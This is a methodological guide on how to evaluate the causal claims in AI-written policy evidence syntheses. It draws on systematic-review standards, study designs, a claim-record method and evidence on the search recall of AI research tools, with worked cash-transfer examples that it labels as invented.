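# How to judge the causal conclusions of AI-written policy evidence syntheses

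## What an AI-written policy synthesis is and which standards apply to it

An AI-written policy synthesis is a text in which a language model draws one answer to a policy question from many studies. Analysts and officials now request such texts routinely. They might ask, for example, whether cash transfers (regular payments to poor families) keep children in school. Within minutes, an AI research assistant, which searches for studies, reads them and writes up the result, returns a few pages with headings and citations. A sentence near the top will say something like "cash transfers raise school attendance".

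That sentence is a causal claim because it states that changing one thing changes another, not only that the two occur together. Children in families with transfers might attend school more often because well-organised parents are more likely both to apply for transfers and to get their children to school. Professional research reviewers have spent decades working out how to tell these cases apart and how to combine many studies without misleading themselves. Their rules are the natural standard for an AI-written synthesis, though they fit awkwardly in places because the people who wrote them mostly had human reviewers in mind.

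### How a systematic review reaches its answer

The most demanding kind of synthesis is the systematic review, in which reviewers fix their method in advance, search exhaustively and assess every study they include. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), the first chapter of the reviewers' handbook from the health-research organisation Cochrane, names bias as the main problem with looking up studies ad hoc. A person who already thinks transfers work will tend to find, remember and trust the studies that agree. Each step of a systematic review helps reduce this bias.

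The team begins with a protocol, a published plan that sets out the question, the kinds of study that are eligible and the methods of analysis. For a question about effects, reviewers usually specify the population (school-age children in low-income countries, for example), the intervention (cash transfers), the comparison (no transfers) and the outcome (days of school attended). The plan stops them from changing the question to fit the results. It also commits them to a short list of subgroups, because a team that tests enough subgroups will eventually find one where the effect looks striking by chance. Lasserson and colleagues concede that reviewers often know some of the evidence before they start, which is one reason they want methodologists on the team as well as experts in the topic.

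Reviewers next search for studies. According to Wills (2026), in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, a comprehensive search involves running preliminary searches, writing a full search strategy, having it peer reviewed, correcting it, and translating its syntax and subject headings for each additional database. Reviewers search this thoroughly, and also look for unpublished and foreign-language work, because a study's findings can affect whether and where it is published, and evaluations with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished.

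In screening, reviewers check the search results against the protocol's criteria, first by title and abstract and then by full text. This keeps them from including a weak study because they like its result. In data extraction, they copy each included study's sample, setting, effect and margin of error into a common form, which guards against misreading a paper or picking its most flattering number. Cochrane wants at least two people to do these jobs independently and will not publish a review by a single author.

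The reviewers next judge each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. They choose the criteria beforehand so that they cannot mark a study leniently once they have seen its result. They weigh the studies against each other only after this assessment. Where the studies are similar enough, they calculate a pooled estimate, an average effect in which more precise studies count for more. Counting the studies for and against would instead give a survey of 80 households the same weight as a survey of 8,000. The conclusion gives the effect on each outcome with a rating of how far the evidence can be trusted, so that readers do not mistake a weakly supported finding for a well-supported one.

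### How a research assistant produces a similar-looking text

An AI research assistant uses a language model to turn a query in ordinary language into search strings, which it sends to a web search engine or a database of papers. The search returns a list of documents, ranked mostly by how closely each one matches the query in words or meaning. The assistant opens some of the results, but papers are long and many are behind paywalls, so the model often receives only an abstract or a few passages. It then uses those passages to generate the answer piece by piece. More elaborate systems repeat the searching and reading many times, sometimes with several agents working in parallel, before they write anything.

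Both the passages a model is given and its training shape what it writes. A model trained on thousands of pages about cash transfers is already more likely to give one answer than another before it receives any studies. Readers can't tell from the finished paragraph how much of the conclusion came from this prior expectation. Even a correct citation establishes only that the system attached a study to the sentence, and the system might have written the same sentence without that study.

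| Review step | What a research assistant usually does | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Skips it; the question can shift as the model rewrites the query | The user's own question |
| Search | Runs it partly in the open | Sometimes the queries and sites, seldom any estimate of what is missing |
| Screening | Does it out of sight, through ranking and the choice of what to open | The studies it cited, without those it passed over |
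| Data extraction | Does it out of sight, passage by passage | Selected numbers in the text |
| Bias assessment | Skips it, or adds a remark on study design | A phrase such as "a rigorous evaluation" |
| Weighting | Does it out of sight, in the choice of words | "Most studies find…" |
| Conclusion | Writes it openly | All of it, in fluent prose |

The EPPI-Centre, a unit at University College London that develops methods for reviewing policy research, described the output of such tools in slides on how to evaluate them. It said the output looks like a research report but rests on an incomplete search, contains no critical appraisal and summarises primary studies alongside systematic reviews. The last fault is easy to overlook. If a review covers twelve trials and the assistant cites both the review and four of those trials, those four are counted twice.

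Those slides describe an earlier generation of tools, and so do most published error rates. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a review of 19 evaluations, found that the median share of wrong risk-of-bias judgements was 27%, but newer models have since replaced the ones evaluated. The steps of a synthesis also don't have to stay hidden. If a user asks for a written plan, a list of rejected studies and a table of extracted effects, a current system will supply them. The user still has to check whether the list of rejected studies matches what the system actually did.

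### What lets a study support a causal claim

A study needs an identification strategy, a feature of its design that separates cause from coincidence. Simply comparing families with and without transfers does not do this. Policy researchers rely mainly on four identification strategies. The examples below all concern cash transfers, and the numbers are invented.

In a randomised trial, a government draws lots among 200 villages and pays cash transfers in half of them. Because the villages are chosen at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences, so a later gap in attendance is the effect of the transfers.

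Difference-in-differences can estimate a policy's effect without assigning the policy by lottery. For example, one province introduces transfers and its neighbour does not. School attendance rises from 70% to 80% in the first province and from 72% to 76% in the second. The researcher subtracts the second province's change from the first's, (80 − 70) − (76 − 72), to get an estimated effect of 6 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if attendance would have changed by the same amount in both provinces without the transfers. If the first province also built schools that year, the 6 points include any effect of the new schools.

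A regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Suppose that families with a poverty score below 40 qualify for transfers. Families at 39 and 41 are nearly the same, but only those at 39 get the money, so a jump in attendance exactly at the cut-off suggests that the transfers caused it. This inference holds only if families cannot change their own scores to qualify and no other benefit starts at the same score. Even then, the result describes families near the cut-off and does not show what transfers do for the very poorest.

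To use an instrumental variable, the researcher looks for something that affects whether families receive transfers but doesn't affect attendance in any other way, such as distance from the enrolment office. Suppose 60% of families near the office enrol, compared with 20% of those far away, and attendance is 2 percentage points higher near the office. The extra 40% of families who enrolled must account for the whole gap, so the effect per enrolled family is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 percentage points. This is the effect for families whose enrolment depends on distance. The estimate is not valid if the office is in the town with the best school, because distance then also affects attendance through access to that school.

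An AI-written synthesis can reduce all of this to "studies find". The reader then cannot tell whether the claim is based on a lottery or on a comparison of parents who applied with parents who did not.

### Why policy research is harder to review than clinical research

Policy reviewers seldom have enough randomised trials to rely on them alone, as reviewers of medicines often do. A national pension reform applies to everyone at once, and few ministers would assign a minimum wage at random. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the other three designs, each of which rests on an assumption that has to be justified case by case.

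The studies are also harder to find. Large medical databases index papers under a controlled list of subject headings. Policy research is spread over economics, education, criminology and other fields that use different words for the same thing, and much of it is grey literature, meaning reports that ministries, development banks, charities and consultancies issue outside academic journals. Economists circulate working papers for years, so one study may exist in several versions with different estimates. An assistant that searches the open web can find reports that no journal database holds, but it will also find press releases and advocacy pages that repeat a single finding many times.

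A policy's effect also depends on where it is carried out, because policies work through local institutions, whereas drugs work on bodies that are broadly alike. A cash transfer may raise attendance where school fees kept children at home and do nothing where the teacher never turns up. The average effect across two such places is accurate for neither. An official who reads only that transfers raise attendance still doesn't know whether they would do so in her district, which is what she most needs to know.

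### Who writes the standards

Four organisations set most of the rules. Cochrane covers health. The Campbell Collaboration covers social policy, including education, crime and international development, and is the closest match for most questions officials ask. JBI, at the University of Adelaide, covers health care and has long been strong in qualitative evidence. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence covers conservation and environmental management.

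Their documents cover reporting, conduct and the rating of evidence. PRISMA, a checklist that all kinds of reviewers use, sets out what authors must disclose about their search, selection and results. A team could carry out a poor search, describe it faithfully and still comply with PRISMA. Conduct standards govern how the review is carried out. The Campbell Collaboration's *Standards for reviews* combine conduct and reporting in 35 items under seven headings. Authors must affirm that they meet these standards before the organisation's journal will publish a protocol or a review. GRADE is a method for rating the certainty of the whole body of evidence on one outcome, from high to very low.

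Human reviewers do not always follow these rules. In *The Campbell Collaboration's systematic review of school-based anti-bullying interventions*, Littell and Gorman (2022) concluded that this review, on a central policy topic, did not meet Campbell's own mandatory standards. They describe adherence across Cochrane and Campbell reviews as uneven. The Cochrane or Campbell name therefore does not prove that a review is good, and anyone who tests an AI system against a human review needs to check the quality of that review first.

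Cochrane (2026) reports that its methodologists are helping to lead a partial update of PRISMA to cover AI tools, and that several conduct standards are also being revised.

### What the standard-setters ask of people who use AI

In late 2025 the four organisations took a common position on AI in a statement that four journals published simultaneously (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025). Authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it does not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result and for the decision to use AI, and a human must oversee the work. They must also meet the legal and ethical rules on matters such as copyright and data protection.

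The reporting duty is the most specific. Authors have to declare any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement. Examples include deciding whether a study is eligible, assessing its risk of bias, extracting its data, synthesising two or more studies, rating the certainty of the evidence, and drafting text that summarises the strength of the evidence. Authors generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar. For each declared use, they give the tool's name, version and date, its purpose, their reasons for thinking it sound enough for this review, its limitations, and any interest they hold in it.

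That duty covers almost everything a research assistant does, but it presupposes an author. When an official pastes an assistant's answer into a ministerial brief, nobody has justified the choice of tool, and the company that built it does not sign the brief. The sensible reading is that whoever puts the text forward takes on the author's obligations.

The statement is based on RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), a collection of three papers. The first makes recommendations for each role in the field, from reviewers to software developers. The second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. According to Thomas and Hair's April 2026 presentation, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the collection began as a single paper in September 2024 and became three papers in the summer of 2025, which were updated twice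 more and then submitted to a journal. Cochrane treats the collection as a living document and was still teaching from it in a November 2026 webinar on *Building and evaluating AI tools*.

One of Thomas and Hair's slides reads only "Summarisation is not synthesis". Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* goes through the April 2026 version of RAISE step by step. The company sells review software and warns that this is its own reading and that it has no link with RAISE. On that reading, AI search is good for scoping a topic or adding to a conventional search, but some AI search tools have returned fewer than half the studies that a conventional search found. Reviewers may use AI for screening and extraction after testing it within the review itself. They may use it only to supplement human judgement when assessing bias. Language models are "not acceptable for use"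 in combining results across studies.

Taken literally, that last verdict rules out AI-written policy syntheses altogether, because their purpose is to combine results across studies. The argument behind it is narrower. As Nested Knowledge explains the RAISE position, synthesis involves considering whether studies can validly be combined and testing whether the analysis is robust, and a model that condenses text does neither. That is a good objection to condensing text, but it has less force against a system that puts the extracted effects in a table, writes code for a pooled estimate and runs the code again without the weakest studies. The same guidance allows for AI-written analysis code if the reviewer is competent to check it. The verdict also concerns the tools of early 2026. It works best as a default that leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to rely on the conclusion. Thomas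 and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on an acceptable level of performance, so it is unsettled how much proof would be enough.

### What still applies to a quick briefing

Many users of AI research assistants will object, fairly, that they never asked for a systematic review. A briefing due in a few days cannot have a peer-reviewed search strategy, and the realistic alternative is an analyst with a search engine and two free hours. An AI assistant that reads forty papers may well be an improvement on that.

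When time is short, reviewers simplify or skip some steps and call the result a rapid review. Flemyng and colleagues note that often only one person screens the abstracts in these reviews, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and that using AI as a second screener could reduce this risk. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Cochrane's methods group for rapid reviews warns that pressure for speed makes AI especially appealing and potentially risky. The group still calls for transparency, human oversight, reproducibility and evaluation of the AI for the task at hand.

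Some standards make a synthesis more complete but take time to meet, such as a published protocol, an exhaustive search and a second screener. An analyst in a hurry can skip these if the briefing says so. Standards for whether the claims are true apply regardless of the deadline, because "Cash transfers raise school attendance" is the same claim in a two-page briefing as in a 200-page review. The cited studies must exist and must report what the briefing attributes to them. The wording must be no stronger than the study designs allow, and a review and the trials it includes must not be counted as separate evidence. The briefing should also state the date and scope of the search, the tool and version used, and the name of a person responsible for the briefing.

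Bias assessment can be done in part on a short deadline. An analyst with a few days won't complete a formal appraisal of forty studies, but can look up the identification strategy of the three or four that the conclusion mainly depends on. How much more to check depends on how the synthesis will be used. Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to consider who will use a synthesis and how much error in its conclusions those users can tolerate. An official deciding whether to end payments to a million families can tolerate far less error than one deciding whether to commission a proper review.

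## Listing the causal claims to be checked

To check a synthesis, an analyst has to break it into a list of causal claims, each with its own outcome, comparison and cited studies. The list is only useful if she also knows exactly what the official wanted to find out, because a true, well-supported claim can still answer a different question.

### Turning the request into an answerable question

If a minister asks whether cash transfers help girls' education, an assistant could report effects on enrolment (whether a girl is on the school register), attendance, test scores or years of schooling. It could also mix payments that families receive only if their daughters attend school with payments that carry no such condition. If most of the studies it finds measure enrolment, it is likely to answer about enrolment alone, and the minister may never notice that it has answered a narrower question.

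The analyst can prevent this by fixing the population, policy, comparison and outcome, as reviewers do in a protocol, and adding the setting and period. For example, the question could be: "Among girls aged 11 to 16 in poor rural households in low-income countries, do monthly payments with no attendance condition, compared with no payments, raise the share of school days attended over the first two years?" The comparison needs particular care because a finance ministry may be choosing between cash and school meals, and studies that compare cash with nothing do not show which works better. If no study fits the narrow question, the analyst can widen it, but she should write down which part she relaxed.

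*Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?* (Kappe and Dzebo, 2025) describes tests of AI Reader, a Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) tool that uses language models to extract information from policy documents. The researchers ran it about ten times on each of four documents. Broad, exploratory questions often produced generic and repetitive answers, or none. A broad but structured search instruction combined with a narrow analytical question worked best. The tool eventually reached about 85% agreement with the researchers' own analysis, but this figure is probably too high because they had tuned the questions on the same four documents.

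A model may also give a definite answer when the question leaves out something important. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, used published economics and finance papers to test how well models predict the sign of an effect in a described setting. In one variation, which removed the setting and allowed "Unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose "Unknown" for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions. Some effects have the same sign almost everywhere, so "Unknown" was not always the best answer, and newer models may be more careful. Still, an analyst shouldn't count on the assistant to tell her that her question is too vague.

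### The claim record

The analyst then goes through the synthesis and writes out each causal claim as a claim record with eight fields.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Policy | The action and its type, such as "monthly payments with no conditions" |
| Comparison | No policy, a different policy, or the same people at an earlier date |
| Outcome | What the researchers measured, and in what unit |
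| Setting | Who, where and when |
| Sign | Increase, decrease, no detectable effect or mixed |
| Size | The change, its unit, the starting level and the margin of error |
| Strength of wording | A level from 0 to 4, with the exact words |
| Cited studies | The studies attached to this claim, as opposed to the whole paragraph |

If the synthesis gives no information for a field, she writes "not stated" rather than filling the gap from her own knowledge. The list omits the study's identification strategy because the synthesis may describe it wrongly. She will have to get that from the study itself.

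Economists have used similar records to map their own literature. In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to extract claims from 44,852 working papers and record each claim's cause, outcome, type of relationship and supporting method. They also collected the direction and size of effects but left these out of their main analysis because papers report them inconsistently. An official needs both, so the analyst has to deal with the inconsistent reporting herself.

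Lee and colleagues' definitions are a good start for recording the sign of each effect. They record an increase or a decrease only when a study reports a statistically significant effect. "Mixed" covers effects that differ between subgroups or specifications, and equally central results that point in opposite directions. The fourth category, "none", means that a study found no statistically significant effect, which is easy to misread as evidence that there is no effect. Suppose a small trial estimates that transfers raise attendance by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8 points either way. This result would be recorded as "none", but the true effect could be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 13.

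The size field needs a starting level because relative changes can mislead. *Perioperative oxygen therapy* (2025), an overview of research on surgical patients, reports that an 18% reduction in infections means 7 fewer cases per 1,000 patients if 40 of them would otherwise have had one, and 72 fewer if 400 would have. Similarly, "attendance rose by 10%" could mean a rise from 50% to 55%, or to 60% if the writer meant percentage points.

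### A scale for the strength of wording

| Level | Typical wording | What the writer is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "is associated with", "is higher among" | The two things occur together |
| 1 | "may increase", "could increase" | The policy possibly has this effect |
| 2 | "probably increases" | The policy is likely to have this effect |
| 3 | "increases", "leads to", "thanks to" | The policy had this effect where researchers studied it |
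| 4 | "would increase if adopted here" | The policy will have this effect in a new place |

Levels 1 to 3 express increasing confidence in the same claim, but level 4 adds a second claim, about a place that the studies may not cover. Adding "might" does not remove that second claim, so the analyst still classifies "might raise attendance in the northern provinces" as level 4 and notes the hedge beside it.

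In a review that uses GRADE, the hedges have fixed meanings. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (2026) lists "reduces" for high certainty, "probably reduces" for moderate, "may reduce" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* (2021) explains that Cochrane's suggested phrases also express the size of the effect, so "increases slightly" means a small effect with high certainty. An AI assistant can produce the same words when nobody has rated the certainty of the evidence, so the analyst should record the wording as she finds it and look separately for a rating.

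Wording at Level 0 can still imply causation. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, had reviewers rate the linking words in health papers, and over half of them thought "association" carried at least some causal implication. Authors can also make a causal claim without using a causal verb. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (2025) describes medical papers whose authors call something a "risk factor" and then discuss it as a target for action, which makes sense only if it is a cause. Similarly, the recommendation "ministries should expand transfers" presupposes that transfers do some good. Some causal verbs are also easy to miss. *Watch your language* (2022), a survey of 200 observational studies in veterinary science, includes "influences", "impacts" and "contributes to" among its causal words.

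Recording each claim's wording next to the studies it cites makes it possible to catch claims that are stronger in the summary than in the studies. Language models overstate findings, and claims often grow stronger in human experts' summaries too. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) sampled 300 statements from diabetes guidelines and found 114 that were causal. In 31 of these, or 27%, the wording was stronger than in any of the studies cited. The researchers acknowledge that several weaker studies can together justify a stronger claim, so stronger wording is a reason to look closer, not proof of an error.

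### A worked example

The following paragraph is constructed, and so are its three studies. It imitates what an assistant might write about cash transfers and girls' schooling.

> Cash transfers increase girls' school attendance in low-income countries (Study A, Study B). In one rural district, girls' attendance rose from 68% to 77% in two years thanks to the programme (Study C). The transfers work because families no longer need their daughters' help at home. Although the effect may be smaller where schools are far away, extending the programme to the northern provinces would bring thousands of girls back to school (Study B).

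These four sentences contain six causal claims.

| No. | Policy or cause | Comparison | Outcome | Setting | Sign | Size | Wording | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cash transfers, type not stated | Not stated | Girls' attendance | Low-income countries | Increase | Not stated | 3, "increase" | A, B |
| 2 | "The programme" | Same district two years earlier | Girls' attendance | One rural district | Increase | 9 points, from 68% | 3, "thanks to" | C |
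| 3a | Cash transfers | Not stated | Girls' work at home | Not stated | Decrease | Not stated | 3, "because" | None |
| 3b | Less work at home | Not stated | Girls' attendance | Not stated | Increase | Not stated | 3, "because" | None |
| 4a | Transfers where schools are far away | Transfers where schools are near | Girls' attendance | Not stated | Increase, but smaller | Not stated | 1, "may" | Unclear |
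| 4b | Extending the programme | Not extending it (implied) | Girls returning to school | Northern provinces | Increase | "Thousands" | 4, "would" | B |

Claim 2 is easy to miss because "attendance rose" only describes what happened. The words "thanks to the programme" make it a causal claim. When the analyst fills in the comparison, they will see that the 9 points are a before-and-after difference, with no second district to show how much attendance would have risen anyway. The analyst should also check in Study C what "the programme" included, since it might have provided free uniforms or meals as well as cash.

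The third sentence describes a mechanism without citing a source. It contains two causal links and implies that together they explain the rise in attendance. That explanation could be wrong even if both links are real, for example if most of the rise came from families being able to pay school fees. The mechanism sounds like common sense, so a model might supply it without drawing it from any study. It also matters for the decision, because an official who believes it will expect transfers to work wherever girls do a lot of housework.

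The last sentence changes the outcome from attendance to girls "returning to school". Attendance can rise because girls who are already enrolled come on more days, even if no girl returns, so evidence for claim 1 doesn't support claim 4b. The position of the citation also leaves it unclear whether Study B is cited for the remark about distance, the forecast or both. None of the six records specifies whether the payments had conditions, so the paragraph doesn't answer the narrow question about unconditional payments.

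### Comparing a claim with its source

The analyst needs more verdicts than "supported" and "unsupported" when comparing a record with the study cited for it. The policy research institute RAND built a benchmark around this problem, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled claims about policy reports and asked AI systems to judge how faithful each claim was to its report. An AI system drafted the claims, but it struggled to write complex ones, and the researchers had to refine or correct its drafts substantially.

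The RAND report sorted the claims into six categories of truthfulness. The category names come from *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a ChatGPT-written summary on the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, which is a weaker source than the report itself. The examples here are invented and assume a report in which girls' attendance rose from 70% to 75% in villages with transfers, boys' attendance did not change, and a ministry and a teachers' union disagreed about attaching conditions to the transfers.

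| Category | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Explicitly true | Girls' attendance reached 75% in the transfer villages |
| True by inference | Girls there still missed a quarter of school days |
| Partially true | Attendance rose among girls and boys |
| Divergent positions | Payments should depend on attendance |
| Contradicted | Girls' attendance fell in the transfer villages |
| Unsupported | Transfers reduced early marriage |

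The systems chose the right category for 48% to 54% of the claims. According to the ChatGPT summary, the benchmark had 240 claims from 14 reports, and a standard set-up that retrieves passages and passes them to a model scored lowest. A version that first organises the text into a network of linked concepts scored 54%, and one that gives the model long stretches of text scored 53%. With 240 claims, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this ranking may be due to chance. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 80% when the researchers reduced the six categories to true and false.

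Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the researchers relied on individual experts' ratings and did not measure how often the experts agreed. Abdurahaman and colleagues tested baseline configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models. Their scores therefore do not reliably show how often a current assistant makes mistakes. The gap between the two ways of scoring is more informative, since it suggests that partial support is much harder to recognise than plain truth or falsehood.

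According to the same summary, one claim stated that several signs of stress among teachers had all increased by a statistically significant amount. The expert marked it partially true because the report did not give "difficulty coping" as a significant increase, while the network-based system marked it true. Splitting the claim into one record per outcome would have isolated the error, so each claim record should have only one outcome.

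### What splitting loses

Splitting also removes context that a checker may need. In *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, Dzebo and Kappe (2026) of SEI used language models to extract 81,758 short summaries of this kind from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits. They trained classifiers to label the summaries on nine variables, including how effective a policy was and how strongly the outcome could be attributed to it. To save money and get repeatable results, they used small models that turn text into numbers, followed by a simple statistical model.

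Further training (fine-tuning) on manually labelled summaries improved the small models' judgements on six of the nine variables but worsened them on the other three: attribution, outcomes and impact, and whether a policy was coherent with other policies. Dzebo and Kappe's explanation is that these three depend on context and definitions, such as what counts as a strong causal claim. The decline is best supported for attribution, because the results table lists fine-tuned models for the other two, which conflicts with the text. The text also gives an average accuracy of 90%, but the figures in the table average about 85%, with attribution at 80%. Results from small classifiers are weak evidence of how a current language model would perform. But the classifiers' accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points when they also received the extracting model's written reason for choosing each passage, which is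 a good argument for keeping the original sentence and a short note beside every claim record.

Qualifications are easy to lose, so the analyst should copy each one into every record it limits. In the worked example, the warning about distant schools is in claim 4a, and anyone who reads only claim 4b will miss it. Qualifications can also appear far from the claim. Garg and Fetzer extracted claims from only the first 30 pages of each paper and acknowledge that they could miss later caveats.

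A list of records also gives the opening sentence and a passing remark the same weight. A synthesis might describe four successful programmes at length and mention a failed one in half a sentence. Every record could be accurate, and the official would still come away too optimistic. The analyst can therefore write down the one sentence that a reader would repeat to a colleague, and check it as a separate claim. She can also ask someone who has not seen the synthesis to summarise the policy's effects from the records alone, then compare that summary with the original. If the two leave different impressions, splitting the synthesis into records has left out something important.

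Finally, a second person should split at least part of the text independently. Software can break a text into "atomic facts" automatically, but its output needs the same check. Lee and colleagues extracted claims with language models and filtered them automatically, but economists still rejected about one in seven of those they reviewed. Lee and colleagues ran their extraction three times and kept only claims that appeared at least twice, which suits a large dataset where a false entry does more harm than a missing one. An analyst checking a briefing should instead keep every claim that either person found, because a claim missing from her list will never be checked.

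## Checking the search for missing studies

An analyst can check every claim record against its cited study and still reach the wrong answer, because she has no record of the studies the assistant missed.

Precision is the share of a search's results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant material that the search found. Low precision is easy to spot because the irrelevant results are visible. If a study of school meals turns up in a list about cash transfers, the analyst can strike it out. Low recall is harder to notice because the missing studies don't appear in the text. Precision is enough for finding out when a programme started, since that takes only one good source. Recall matters more for judging whether cash transfers work, since that takes all the studies, or at least a fair sample of them.

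### How missing studies change the answer

Suppose there are ten eligible studies of cash transfers, all deserving equal weight. The assistant finds six, whose estimated effects on school attendance average +6 percentage points, and misses four that average +1. It reports +6, but the average across all ten is (6 × 6 + 4 × 1) ÷ 10, or +4. Although every citation is correct, recall is 60% and the synthesis overstates the effect by half.

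The size of the error depends on two things:

error = (1 − recall) × (average of found studies − average of missed studies)

In the example this is 0.4 × 5, or 2 points. If the missed studies had also averaged +6, the estimate would have been less precise but not biased. Even a search with 90% recall can produce a biased estimate: if it finds nine studies averaging +6 and misses one at −4, it overstates the effect by 1 point. When studies have unequal weights, the formula uses the share of the total weight found, so missing one large trial can matter more than missing several small ones.

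The analyst seldom knows the average effect in the missed studies, but she can work out how low it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the studies found show an average rise in attendance of 6 points, and the finance ministry considers transfers worth the money only if attendance rises by at least 3. If the search found 60% of the relevant studies, the missed ones would have to average below −1.5 to bring the overall average under 3, so the conclusion is fairly safe. If the search found only 40%, an average below +1 would be enough. That is quite possible for a policy with some weak results, so the conclusion is fragile.

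The studies an AI assistant misses are unlikely to be random, partly because it chooses what to search for next based on what it has just read. An early favourable study can lead to similar queries, more favourable studies and a decision to stop. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested this on 200 questions from medical reviews, with a fixed pool of 3,169 candidate studies. Two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds and picked one study to read in each. Every study had a score between −1 and +1 for the direction of its evidence. When the researchers listed supporting studies first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies the models read changed by 0.24, although the pool was the same.

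The conclusions of an assistant that reads fifty studies should depend less on their order than those of one that reads four. Xiao and colleagues also built a statistical correction, which reduced the shift by 39% but the average error by only 9%. The correction requires a complete list of candidate studies and the probability that the agent would choose each one. Users of a commercial assistant have neither, so they must look for the missing studies themselves.

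### Which studies tend to go missing

Publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished, affects every search, human or automated. Human reviewers partly make up for this by asking researchers for unpublished results. An assistant that only searches the web cannot find reports that were never put online.

Grey literature is often public but hard for these tools to reach. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies*, researchers in allergy medicine queried several AI platforms in November 2024. In the main case study, the platforms found most of the relevant papers that had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, but not the grey literature without one. Many ministry evaluations have no DOI. The agent in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*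 (2026) had direct access to databases of medical papers and clinical trials. It had no equivalent for economic and policy impact, so it used less reliable web searches for those. Its coverage was thinnest in those two areas, although the researchers whose impact it assessed were also early in their careers and had had little time to influence policy.

Paywalls explain fewer missing studies than one might expect. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested whether Elicit, a commercial research assistant, could find the studies included in four completed reviews. Elicit missed 91 of them. Semantic Scholar, the database it searches, held 76 of the 91, and 51 of those were open access. Elicit missed these 51 because it did not rank them among the 500 most relevant. Differences in access can still cause bias later, when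 an assistant reads free papers in full but only the abstracts of paywalled ones, because a disappointing result for one outcome may appear in a table and not in the abstract.

A search can also miss studies because of their language. ImpactAI, the World Bank's tool for finding evidence on development programmes, supports only studies in English, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. For cash transfers, that would leave out evaluations that Latin American governments published only in Spanish or Portuguese. If researchers write up their most striking results in English and the rest in the local language, excluding the rest also biases the average effect.

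Some tools also favour famous papers. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a 2026 test on four cardiology topics, found that the median paper ChatGPT-5 returned had 130 citations, compared with 97 for Elicit and 31 for the medical database PubMed. People tend to cite striking positive findings more than null ones, so an assistant that ranks by prominence will also favour positive findings. Favouring highly cited papers is not always a fault, though, since researchers may cite a paper often because it is good.

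### How much AI tools find

*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarised 18 evaluations that compared automated search tools with search strategies written by people. Median recall was low, at 17%, but the range was 0% to 97%, so the median is of little use for judging any particular tool. The summary covers research only up to October 2025.

Two tests give a better idea of what AI research assistants do. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* tested ChatGPT's deep research mode against a manual search in dentistry. This mode searches and reads for many minutes before it answers. *TaxoBench* (2026) took the papers that experts had cited on a topic and measured how many of them deep research agents could find.

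| Test | System | Answer key | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Golder | Elicit Pro, February and March 2025 | Four reviews in health and public health | 40% on average |
| *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research* | ChatGPT deep research, 2025 | 23 studies on dental implants | 48% |
| *TaxoBench* | Seven deep research agents | Papers that experts had cited | 21% for the best, o3 |
| *TaxoBench*, re-test | Three newer agents | Papers that experts had cited | 25% for the best |

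*TaxoBench* is the hardest of these tests, and probably too hard to be a good guide to evidence reviews, because experts cite papers for many reasons besides eligibility. The newer agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. An evidence reviewer would usually accept lower precision for higher recall.

Of these tests, the closest to a policy question is one of Lau and Golder's four cases, a review of whether programmes that UK local authorities could fund to increase physical activity are worth their cost. The original team searched 15 databases, screened 4,868 records and included 50 studies. Elicit's final list had 30 entries. Thirteen were eligible, including one the team had missed, so recall was 25%. Nine of the others dated from before 2015, although the researchers had told Elicit to exclude them. An official reading the list would have seen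 plausible titles, with no reason to suspect that three-quarters of the eligible studies were missing.

An AI tool that cites only real papers can still miss most of the relevant evidence. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe two researchers who advised against using ChatGPT for literature reviews because two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. Two years later, after trying deep research, the same researchers strongly recommended it because it found real and influential papers. That is a large gain in precision, but it does not show that recall improved. Avis and colleagues themselves tried three AI tools on 19 evidence products for the UK Foreign Office between October 2024 and April 2025, and found the tools promising for early-stage research but of limited use for complex questions.

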